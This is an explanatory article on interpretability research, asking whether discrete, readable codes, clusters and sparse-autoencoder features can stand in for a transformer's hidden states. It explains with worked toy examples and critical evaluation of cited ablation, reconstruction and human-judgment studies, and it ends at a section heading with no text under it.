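# Can Discrete, Readable Concepts Stand In for a Transformer's Hidden States?

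## Hidden states, discrete codes and the test of replacement

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units. Most current language models are transformers that repeatedly predict the next unit. To get from the text to a prediction, a transformer computes with long lists of real numbers. These numbers result from training, no engineer assigns them a meaning, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have therefore looked for descriptions that people can read, such as an entry from a finite list, a feature that is on or off, a symbol in a named position, or an English sentence.

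A more demanding version of the project is to replace the model's hidden states with a readable description. If the description captures everything the model uses, the model should still work. How close anyone has come depends a good deal on what counts as a description and what counts as working.

### From tokens to hidden states

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which might hold 1,024 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a series of blocks, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each adds to the current token's vector a result computed from the vectors of that token and earlier ones. The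 second part, a feedforward network or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

Attention and the MLP each compute a result and add it to the vector they receive. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes the MLP step as h ← h + MLP(h). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. In a toy model with two numbers per token instead of 1,024, if the embedding is (1, 0), attention adds (0.2, 0.5) and the MLP adds (−0.4, −0.2), then the hidden state after the first block is (0.8, 0.3).

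There is little reason to expect each number in a hidden state to have its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same predictions. For example, a quarter turn changes (0.8, 0.3) into (−0.3, 0.8) without changing the model's behaviour. QuaRot, one of the compression methods covered in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), uses such a rotation to remove a few extreme values without changing the output. Because the coordinates can be rotated freely, a single coordinate has no fixed meaning, so it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions.

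But there are too few independent directions for each neuron to have its own. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons (its internal units) as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their output.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of crowding in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into a two-dimensional vector and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more features than the vector had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

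Two features stored in one dimension are enough to show the mechanics. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1. If only the first is active, the stored number is 1. Multiplying that number by each direction and setting negative results to zero gives 1 and 0, which correctly recovers both features. If both are active, the stored number is 0 and both are lost. If each feature is active independently one time in a hundred, this happens only once in 10,000 inputs, and the dimension holds twice as many features. But a person inspecting that one number is looking at two unrelated features at once. How far this carries over to large models is less settled, and the experimenters call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

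### Discrete, sparse, symbolic, interpretable

Discussions of readable hidden states often conflate four properties. A description is discrete if it comes from a finite list of possibilities. It is sparse if only a few of its many components are active at a time. It is symbolic if it consists of items that rules can combine according to their positions, as a grammar combines a subject with a verb. It is interpretable if a person can name what it stands for and check the name against new examples.

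Discreteness alone is easy to achieve. A computer stores every number with finite precision, so an ordinary 16-bit hidden state already comes from a finite, though extremely long, list of possible vectors. Coarser rounding shortens the list. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) defines the common 4-bit scheme as dividing the vector by a step size, rounding each coordinate to a whole number from −7 to 7, and multiplying by the step size again. In the simplest setting, the step is the largest absolute value in the vector divided by 7. For (0.8, 0.3), that gives a step of 0.114, a rounded vector of (7, 3) and a rebuilt vector of (0.8, 0.34). Apart from the step size, which remains a fine-grained number, the result is discrete. But it is no more readable than before, because the 7 and the 3 are still coordinates along arbitrary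 axes.

A sparse autoencoder has the opposite profile. It is a small added network that rewrites a hidden state h as a weighted sum of learned feature vectors:

f = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + b′

The matrix E and the offset b turn the hidden state into a list of feature strengths f, usually much longer than h, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The columns of D are the feature vectors, and ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the number of active features or their total strength. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, aiming for about 80 or 160 active features per token out of about 16,000 or 65,000. The resulting code is sparse, and people can often name its features, but it isn't discrete because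 feature strengths are continuous. A feature for months of the year can have strength 0.3 or 4.1, which changes the rebuilt vector, but the name "month" doesn't record the strength.

A codebook is a finite list of learned vectors, or codes, each with an index. "Code 2543 is active" is a discrete statement, but it means nothing to a reader until someone collects the inputs that activate the code. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built codebooks into language models. By collecting these inputs for a small model they had trained on sequences of two-digit numbers, they found that code 2543 in one layer responded to the 0 in 40. But writing about the work for the Stanford AI Lab, they acknowledge that many codes in their larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

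A rounded vector, a list of feature strengths and a code index all lack the rules of combination that would make them symbolic. Parse trees have such rules, as do structures that put a filler such as "dogs" into a role such as "subject". Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models move towards the symbolic end of the range without anyone building this in. Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete when a small part of a network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. One example is a translation model in which changing one neuron moved a French verb from the past tense to the present. This definition makes interpretability and causal effect part of discreteness, which suits a survey of grammar but would exclude the 4-bit grid and every code that nobody has named.

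### Choosing the nearest code

Vector quantization replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the toy model has three codes, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The hidden state (0.8, 0.3) lies at a squared distance of 0.13 from A, 1.13 from B and 4.93 from C. A therefore replaces it, with a reconstruction error of √0.13, or about 0.36. The hidden state (1.2, −0.2) is also nearest to A, so quantization replaces both states with the same vector and loses the difference between them.

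Tamkin and colleagues use a variant that compares directions instead of distances. It picks the k codes whose directions are closest to the hidden state's and passes on their sum. With k = 1, the example still selects A, because the cosine of the angle is 0.94 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.91 for C. With k = 2, the output is A + B = (1, 1), and the squared error rises from 0.13 to 0.53. Using more codes helps only if training has made their sums close to the hidden states. Comparing directions also ignores length, so (8, 3) selects A just as (0.8, 0.3) does. Because the codes tended to grow during training and destabilise it, Tamkin and colleagues added a second loss term that keeps the chosen codes close to the hidden states they replace.

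Choosing a code makes training difficult. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss. If (0.8, 0.3) changes to (0.81, 0.3), the choice is still A, so the output stays the same. The output jumps at the borders between regions, but everywhere else the gradient is zero, so the layers before the codebook would have nothing to learn from.

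The straight-through estimator gets around this by using different rules in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model uses code A. In the backward pass, the training procedure treats the codebook as if it had left the hidden state untouched, and passes the gradient at the output unchanged to the earlier layers. If the loss would fall with an output further to the left, training pushes the hidden state to the left, even though this push doesn't change the output until the state crosses into another code's region. The gradient is technically wrong, but it works well enough that Tamkin and colleagues, who credit the method to Bengio and colleagues (2013) and van den Oord and colleagues (2017), could train 24-layer networks with a codebook in every layer. Among the codes, only the chosen ones also receive gradients, so a code that no input selects stays where it is.

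*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses another substitute for the missing gradient. It rounds each feature to 0 or 1 and, during backpropagation, uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.02 four units away, so training acts mostly on features that are close to switching.

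A codebook makes the set of possible states discrete, but each chosen code still enters the next layer as a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the arithmetic there remains continuous. With one code chosen from 10,000, a researcher could list every vector the codebook can pass on and work out what the next layer does with each. With eight codes at a time, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, which is too many to list.

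### How much a code can carry

The same count gives the capacity of a codebook. There are "C choose k" ways to choose k codes from C when order doesn't matter, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the most information, in bits, that the choice can carry. For C = 10,000, Tamkin and colleagues calculate 14 bits for one code, 91 for eight and 804 for a hundred, rounding up. A vector of 1,024 numbers has 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number and 4,096 at 4 bits per number. Eight codes can therefore carry about half a percent of what the vector could hold at 16 bits per number.

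That comparison needs two corrections. First, 91 bits covers only one attention head. The larger codebook model has 16 heads in each layer, each with its own codebook, so eight codes per head come to 1,456 bits per layer for each token. Second, counting every code in a codebook can overstate the information it carries, because most codes may never be used after training. In the first MLP layer of the small model trained on two-digit numbers, only 11 of the 10,000 codes occurred on the evaluation data, so a choice among them carries at most 3.5 bits.

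The figure of 16,384 is much further off, because a model doesn't use anything like all the bits in its vectors. Much of the precision is dispensable. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input of every linear layer to 4 bits, after a suitable rotation, they threw away three quarters of the raw bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent in their models. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. It corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is still undecided.)

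Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues measured usable capacity more directly in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They froze a language model, put one adjustable vector in front of the input and optimised it until the model reproduced a given text. The drop in the model's uncertainty about the text, in bits, measures how much information the vector supplied. Tamkin and colleagues had fitted codebooks to one of the models tested, Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. For that model, the drop was about 430 bits for ordinary prose and 630 for random words, both less than 4 percent of 16,384 bits.

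These figures are not upper limits. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the target text one token at a time and recovered 1,639 to 1,874 bits from a single vector in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where Kuratov and colleagues had measured about 790. But they also found that placing a vector that reproduces its text perfectly in front of the prompt can almost entirely destroy performance on tests that require generating an answer, even though the model can still read the original text. The capacity that an optimiser can force out of a vector is therefore a poor guide to what hidden states carry in normal use. To study normal use, Cho and colleagues used their binary autoencoder to estimate the information in the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B at different depths. At each layer it grew with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, which they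 interpret as a fixed bandwidth per layer.

None of this firmly establishes how many bits a hidden state uses, but it means that going from 16,384 bits to 91 could be far less destructive than it looks. Finding out requires replacing the hidden state with the discrete code and checking how well the model still works.

### From description to replacement

"This concept stands in for the hidden state" can mean at least five things, roughly in order of ambition:

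1. The concept describes the state. It is present when the state has some property and absent otherwise.
2. The concepts reconstruct the state. From them alone one can rebuild a vector close to the original.
3. The concepts replace the state. With the rebuilt vector in place of the original, the model behaves as before.
4. A person can edit the concepts, and the output changes as predicted.
5. The concepts are the only thing passed on. Later layers receive nothing else.

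Description is the easiest to establish and the least informative. A researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to detect from hidden states whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the probe may be very accurate even if the model never uses that information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the basic weaknesses of methods that explain a model after training.

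Reconstruction has a standard score, the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state. For replacement there is a direct test. Run the model up to some layer, take out the hidden state, put in the rebuilt vector, let the remaining layers run, and measure the change in the cross-entropy loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common way to scale the result:

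loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt vector) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

Here "zeros" means replacing the hidden state with a vector of zeros, which normally wrecks the model. A score of 1 means the swap did no damage, and 0 means it was no better than using zeros. This scale makes the swap look less harmful than it is. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with the rebuilt vector. The score is 0.95, but the increase of 0.4 in the loss raises perplexity by about half.

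High scores on reconstruction don't guarantee high scores on replacement. He and colleagues found that their autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variance in nearly every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. But while the model kept most of its performance when they replaced states in the first two layers, it lost markedly more in the next few and did better again in deeper layers. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the replacement results. Presumably, later layers sometimes depend heavily on the small part of the vector that is lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that its theoretical guarantees cover information that newly fitted readouts can recover from the rebuilt vector, not whether the original model's frozen layers can use that vector.

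Replacement sometimes works nearly perfectly. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studies a transformer that predicts the course of patients' diseases. Its autoencoders used 15 to 21 active features per token, explained more than 99.7 percent of the variance, and left the model's top prediction unchanged in about 98 percent of cases. The transformer has only 2.2 million parameters, two layers with an autoencoder each, and a vocabulary of 1,133 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

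How well codes replace hidden states also depends on whether the model is trained with them. When Tamkin and colleagues froze a 24-layer language model and trained codes only to reconstruct its hidden states, the model with codes in place predicted 28 percent of next tokens correctly. When they trained the model and the codes together, it predicted 46 percent correctly, against about 51 percent for a comparable model without codes. They didn't tune every variant exhaustively, but tuning is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The codes were a poor substitute for the original network's hidden states, but a fairly good one once the network had adjusted to them. This makes them much less useful to someone who wants to understand an existing model than to someone who is free to train a new one.

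Whether a model "behaves as before" also depends on which behaviour one measures. In the experiments of Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the settings that raised perplexity by 6 to 16 percent cut accuracy on factual questions, asked without any reference text, by 10 to 23 percent. The losses were mostly of rare knowledge, and a fact that none of the other models in the study had was six to eight times as likely to disappear as one they all had. Perplexity still ranked the settings correctly in 33 of 34 comparisons, so it is a fair way to compare two replacements, though it is a poor measure of how much either one degrades the model. The same caution should apply to codes and features, which are usually judged by the loss on running text.

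Editing is partly a separate matter from replacement. He and colleagues could push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests by strengthening selected features. This requires only that those features have a causal effect, not that the whole dictionary can replace the hidden state. A successful edit shows that a concept affects the output, but doesn't show what else does.

Only the last claim closes that gap, and it depends on how the network is built. Gao and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They include designs with a side channel, which lets information bypass the concepts in continuous form, but regard these as trading some fidelity for performance. Requiring that the concepts be the only thing passed on is stricter, and a model can easily fail to meet that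 requirement. For example, when Tamkin and colleagues' models have codebooks only on the attention heads, every MLP still adds its uncoded output to the residual stream.

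## Sorting a trained model's hidden states into concepts

To explain a model they already have, researchers can record its hidden states on many texts and sort them into groups. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas retraining it with codebooks inside, as Tamkin and colleagues did, produces a different model. If the words whose hidden states fall into a group have something in common, the group is a candidate concept, and one can describe a new hidden state by naming its group.

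### Clustering the recordings

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. They recorded its hidden states for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text and grouped them by hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each state in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the states and their group's average. They stopped merging at 1,000 groups per layer.

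Annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 of them, or 87 percent, meaningful. Some groups were more specific than grammatical categories. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained decimal numbers used as sums of money. One group put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", although nothing in the sentences indicated anyone's sex.

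Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of states, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of states. Dalvi and colleagues give a figure of about 400 GB for 200,000 states. At that rate, a million states would need 25 times as much.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses such clusters to explain single predictions. Its method, LACOAT, clusters the hidden states of a model's training texts, keeping at most 20 occurrences of each word to keep the clustering manageable. For a new text, it picks out the tokens that contributed most to the prediction, and a small classifier assigns each token's hidden state to one of 400 or 600 clusters. ChatGPT then describes what the cluster and the text have in common. Four annotators reviewed 50 cases and found the clusters helpful in 44, but ChatGPT's descriptions helpful in only 17. In the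 last layer of a BERT model trained on movie reviews, the classifier picked the right cluster only 68 percent of the time.

K-means needs much less computation, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of states. It starts with K points, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats this until the points stop moving. The final points serve as a codebook, and assigning a new state to the nearest of them is vector quantization.

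K-means takes less computation than hierarchical clustering, but it doesn't necessarily give worse concepts. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) ran both methods on the hidden states for the same 245,000 word occurrences, taken from a BERT model fine-tuned (trained further) to label parts of speech. They counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 95 percent of its words had that label. 60 percent of the K-means clusters matched, compared with 48 percent of the hierarchical ones. Grammatical labels are a narrow test of meaning, but K-means also did better on two other sets of linguistic labels.

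### Learning the codes

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) proposed VQLC in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, partly because they suspected that K-means gives less coherent concepts. The comparison by Hawasly and colleagues doesn't support that suspicion. VQLC works on hidden states from the last layer of a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Like K-means, it assigns each state to the nearest of a fixed number of points, but it learns the space in which it measures distance.

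An encoder first turns the hidden state h into a vector z of the same length:

z = LN(W h + b + r(h))

Here r is a small two-layer network with 128 internal units, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales the result to a standard mean and spread. The direct path W h is meant to keep z close to the original state, while r allows some reshaping. Engineers call this a residual encoder because r only adds a correction to the direct path.

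VQLC then replaces z with e, the nearest of 400 codes by squared distance. To spread the codes out at the start, it takes the encoded state farthest from the average as the first code. Each later code is the encoded state farthest from its nearest existing code.

During training, every code follows a moving average of the states assigned to it. For each code, VQLC keeps a running count n and a running sum m, which it updates after every batch of states:

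n ← 0.99 n + 0.01 × (number of states assigned in this batch)

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 × (sum of those states)

e ← m ÷ n

Suppose a code is at (1, 0), with a count of 10 and a running sum of (10, 0), and it receives ten states from the next batch, with an average of (0.8, 0.3). The count stays at 10, the sum becomes (9.98, 0.03), and the code moves to (0.998, 0.003), one percent of the way to that average. If the code receives no states from a batch, its count and sum shrink by the same factor, so it doesn't move.

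A code that starts in an empty region attracts no states, so it never moves to where the states are. Such codes are called dead, and a codebook has collapsed when most of its codes are dead. Once a code has gone unused for 100 training steps, VQLC can move it onto one of the states in the current batch that lie farthest from their assigned codes. It revives at most two codes per step. In the one setting where Yu and colleagues tested VQLC without revival, the concepts had slightly less effect on the model's predictions.

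A decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the code alone. Like the encoder, it combines a direct linear path with a small correction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt state. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen code, so that states don't keep switching between codes. The gradient changes only the encoder and the decoder, passing the codebook by the straight-through method, while the moving averages take care of the codes.

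After training, VQLC freezes the encoder, runs all the training texts through it once more, and averages the encoded states assigned to each code to get a concept vector. The code itself would be a less exact summary, because its moving average still contains outputs from earlier versions of the encoder. A person reads the concept as the list of words, or sometimes whole sentences, whose states were averaged. In news stories, one concept contained the baseball players Sheffield, Ramirez and Jeter, and another contained the football clubs Everton, Arsenal and Chelsea.

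VQLC's clearest advantage is its memory use. With 500,000 hidden states from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, VQLC needed 2.54 GB and K-means needed 17.52 GB, though K-means was faster, taking seven minutes to VQLC's nine. LACOAT's hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 states and failed on larger sets. VQLC's memory use hardly grows with more states because it processes them in small batches. K-means also has a batch version, but it wasn't tested, so VQLC's advantage over K-means may have little to do with learned codes.

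### Predicting a higher layer

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the same information appears in successive layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu et al., 2025) introduces CLVQ-VAE, a method designed to find concepts that capture what a model does with the information between two layers. It encodes the hidden states of a lower layer and trains its decoder to produce those of a higher one. In BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, these are layers 8 and 12.

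The encoder mixes the original state with a transformed version of it, and the transformed part makes up at most half of the mixture. The codebook again has 400 entries updated by moving averages, but they start at K-means centres. During training, CLVQ-VAE draws a code at random from the nearest five instead of always using the nearest, with probabilities proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared distance. In the earlier toy example, the distances from (0.8, 0.3) to the codes A, B and C were 0.13, 1.13 and 4.93, so the method would choose A 73 percent of the time, B 27 percent and C less than 1 percent. Codes that are only slightly farther away than the nearest one therefore still receive some states and stay in use.

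Garg and colleagues measure how much of the codebook is in use by applying the perplexity formula to the codes, which gives an effective number of codes. In one series of runs with RoBERTa on movie reviews, this number was 139 for a codebook of 400 and only 185 for one of 1,200. In another series, all with 400 codes, it fell from 210 to 24 when they raised the weight of the commitment loss from 0.1 to 1. It also fell, from 211 to 63, when they let the encoder replace the original state entirely. Choosing randomly among five codes made little difference (211, against 207 for always taking the nearest), so the limit on the encoder and the weak commitment loss probably do more to prevent collapse.

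The decoder is a six-layer transformer. It takes as input the chosen codes for the whole text and, through a side channel, the encoder's outputs from before quantization. Garg and colleagues added the side channel so that the codes could specialise in high-level concepts while the continuous outputs carried the detail. The full system might therefore predict layer 12 accurately even if the codes alone don't contain enough information to predict it.

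### Removing a concept

Both methods rely mainly on ablation as evidence that a concept matters to the model. If v is the concept vector, orthogonal projection removes from the hidden state everything that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v ÷ ‖v‖²) v

For h = (0.8, 0.3) and v = (1, 1), the dot product h·v is 1.1 and ‖v‖² is 2. The method subtracts (1.1/2)v = (0.55, 0.55) from h, which leaves (0.25, −0.25).

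LACOAT had used a cruder version that subtracts the cluster's whole average from the state passed to the final classifier. In RoBERTa, this changed 44 percent of predictions about whether a movie review was positive and 46 percent about whether a comment was toxic. It changed only 9 percent of predictions about whether one sentence follows from another. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information for that task is spread across several concepts. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed fewer than 1 percent of predictions on all three tasks, but that is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given state, so subtracting it leaves most of the state intact, whereas subtracting the average of the state's own cluster may leave very little.

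The VQLC experiments use projection and measure how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. They test BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on movie reviews, toxic comments and AG News (a set of news stories on four topics), which makes 12 settings. K-means produced the largest change in five settings and VQLC in the other seven, including five of the six with Llama and Qwen, which are built to predict the next token. On toxic comments with Llama, for example, the change was 0.123 for VQLC, 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for K-means.

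Over all 12 settings, the changes average about 0.34 for VQLC, 0.33 for LACOAT and 0.31 for K-means. Two thirds of the gap between VQLC and K-means comes from one setting, AG News with BERT, where K-means did unusually badly (0.504 against VQLC's 0.749). VQLC is therefore a substitute for hierarchical clustering that needs less computation, but these results don't show that it finds clearly better concepts than K-means. The test may also have a mismatch, because VQLC's concept vectors are averages of encoded states, while the projection acts on the original states. The direct path should keep the two spaces similar, but neither term of the loss enforces this similarity.

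Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with ready-made sparse autoencoders, using newer models. VQLC's concepts had more effect than the average of all states sharing the same strongest autoencoder feature. But switching off the five strongest features directly had more effect than VQLC on toxic comments with Qwen (0.327 against 0.304) and on AG News with Google's Gemma (0.229 against 0.180).

CLVQ-VAE's main reported result is a 93 percent drop in accuracy, for RoBERTa on movie reviews. For each text, Garg and colleagues found the token that mattered most, looked up its code, and removed the code's direction from the layer-8 state that represents the whole text. They then passed the altered state to a probe that they had trained separately, so the model's own later layers never processed it. *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a summary for general readers by Garg, Yu and Sajjad, overstates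 this result by calling it a drop in "model accuracy" and proof that the concept was the main trigger for the model's reasoning.

The ablation lowered the probe's accuracy from 88 percent to 6 percent. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50 percent. Reversing the probe's answers would give 94 percent, which is higher than its original accuracy, so the altered states still contain the information. The ablation evidently pushed most of the states across the probe's dividing line, which shows that the direction affects the probe's output. The version of the method that rebuilds layer 8 from layer 8 reduced accuracy by 92.8 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for the version that predicts a higher layer, so predicting a higher layer added very little here.

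A more informative control removes a code that belongs to other tokens. Garg and colleagues tried this in nine settings, and the table below gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, for six of them.

| Model and texts | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another code | The text's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, movie reviews | 87.8 | 81.9 | 62.0 | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 72.8 | 68.8 | 28.6 | 9.9 |
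| BERT, movie reviews | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 53.1 |
| BERT, AG News | 74.6 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 83.1 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, AG News | 88.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

Removing a text's own code hurt performance more than removing another code in eight of the nine settings, so the codes capture something specific. But in several settings, removing the wrong code caused most of the same drop. On AG News with RoBERTa, performance fell 44 points with the wrong code removed and 63 with the right one removed. This is probably because the codes in that codebook point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing any of them removes much of what they share. The comparison also slightly favours the right code, because the procedure tended to choose wrong codes far from it.

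Removing the concept found by CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of 12 settings. Clustering had the largest drop in three, the single-layer version in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. On AG News with BERT, removing CLVQ-VAE's concept cut accuracy by 13 percent, while removing the ten strongest features of a single-layer sparse autoencoder cut it by 64 percent, though removing ten directions can naturally have a larger effect than removing one. On AG News with Llama, the drop was 1.6 percent for CLVQ-VAE and 4.7 percent for clustering.

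### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ablation doesn't show whether a concept means anything to a reader. In the CLVQ-VAE evaluation, four language models rated from 1 to 3 how well each method's concept explained a prediction. The paper reports that CLVQ-VAE had the higher average rating in 66.7 percent of pairwise comparisons, made separately for each setting. The overall averages were close: 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for the single-layer version, 1.80 for the cross-layer sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for clustering. The models' ratings agreed well on toxic comments but poorly on movie reviews and AG News.

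Language models acting as judges also ranked VQLC's concepts first in eight of 12 settings. On AG News with Llama, they strongly preferred K-means, even though ablating its concepts had the least effect on the prediction. A concept can therefore look like a good explanation without influencing the prediction much, although the judges also disagreed with each other more in this setting than in any other.

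The human study of CLVQ-VAE has a more convincing design. Fourteen people saw only a word cloud of the concept behind a prediction, without the review, and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. They were right 78 percent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54 percent with clustering, barely better than chance. The model was wrong in about half the cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising good and bad reviews. In one case, a reviewer had praised an actor's "decent imitation" of another, and the model classified the review as negative. The word cloud contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests that the model had treated imitation as a fault.

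But the study used only 19 sentences, all from movie reviews. Because the participants mostly agreed about CLVQ-VAE's word clouds, their 266 judgments amount to far fewer independent observations. The difference between 78 and 54 percent corresponds to four or five sentences.

### Whether the code is enough

A direction can matter a great deal even if the code can't replace the hidden state. Garg and colleagues come closest to testing whether it can, using a version of CLVQ-VAE whose decoder receives only the codes. In seven of nine settings, removing a concept did less damage in this version than in the full one. On movie reviews with BERT, the probe kept 76 percent accuracy after the removal, against 53 percent with the full version. On toxic comments with RoBERTa, the codes-only version did better, in that accuracy after the removal was lower (52 percent against 61). Its codes were more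 similar to one another than the full version's in eight of the nine settings. On AG News with RoBERTa, their average cosine similarity reached 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees.

So the side channel usually helps the codes become distinct and relevant to the task, but the system that produces the better codes never had to rely on them. The comparison covers ablation and similarity but not how accurately each decoder predicts layer 12, which would measure what the codes contain more directly. VQLC has no side channel, and its decoder could supply rebuilt states for a replacement test, but its evaluation instead uses ablation and judgments of the concepts' content.

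The choice of tasks makes sufficiency even harder to judge. One code out of 400 carries at most 8.6 bits, while choosing between two labels takes only one bit and choosing among four takes two. A code that recorded little more than the label could therefore do well in the ablations and still be useless for predicting the next word. CLVQ-VAE's codes do partly reflect the labels. The model assigned the word "entertainment" to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one, and over 90 percent of each code's tokens came from reviews with the matching sentiment. Most codes are less one-sided, so they don't simply restate the label. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification and leave text generation to future work.

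### A forward pass as a row of integers

*Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* (2024), a small experiment, applied codes to a task in which a model must predict the next word. Each sentence introduces two people and stops just before naming one of them, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave some milk to", where the right next word is "John". Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. A circuit is a set of components, here mainly attention heads, that together carry out a task.

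The experimenter recorded the last token's hidden states for 500 such sentences and 500 pieces of random internet text. An autoencoder with a codebook turned each state into one integer code. Each run of the model became a row of 13 integers, one for the embedding and one for each of the 12 layers. Using these integers, a decision tree, which sorts examples by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, told the two kinds of text apart with 93 percent accuracy and at most two questions per example.

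This was less impressive than it sounds. When the experimenter decoded the most important code and applied GPT-2's final matrix to the result, the ten most likely tokens were all names. The code apparently meant that a name should come next, which is enough to distinguish these sentences from random text but not to predict which name.

The second attempt used harder counterexamples, in which a third person gives the milk and neither earlier name is the obvious answer. It also split each layer into its attention and MLP outputs, giving 26 integers per run, and cut the codebook to 32 entries. Accuracy was 89 percent with up to five questions. The most important integer came from the attention part of layer 8, which contains heads known to suppress the repeated name. Working backwards through the tree from that integer led to six places in the network, each containing at least one component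 of the known circuit. Other components were missed, including some of the heads that copy the right name to the output. The match is also loose, because each attention layer has 12 heads and one relevant head is enough to count. A commenter objected that there was no simple baseline and that the test sentences closely resembled the training ones.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, made the idea more precise by applying it to single attention heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 200 features on the heads' outputs for just ten examples, then replaced each output with the index of its strongest feature. A head probably belongs to the circuit if it often produces certain indices on sentences that require the task but never on the counterexamples. On three tasks with known circuits, the method matched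 or beat slower ones in all but one comparison, and it usually took less than 15 seconds.

One integer per head can therefore be enough to find the relevant heads. It can show that a head behaves differently when the task is present, but it can't replace the output that the head passes to later layers. The integer discards the strength of the chosen feature and all information about the other active features, and O'Neill and Bui had already averaged each head's output over all the tokens in the sentence.

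## Making learned features fully on or fully off

One could make a sparse autoencoder's description of a hidden state discrete by keeping the whole list of active features and dropping only their strengths, so that every feature is either on or off. This is a less drastic simplification than O'Neill and Bui's single integer, and it removes the need to explain how a strength of 0.3 differs in meaning from 4.1. Whether the description could still replace the hidden state depends on how much the strengths contribute.

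### How much the strengths hold

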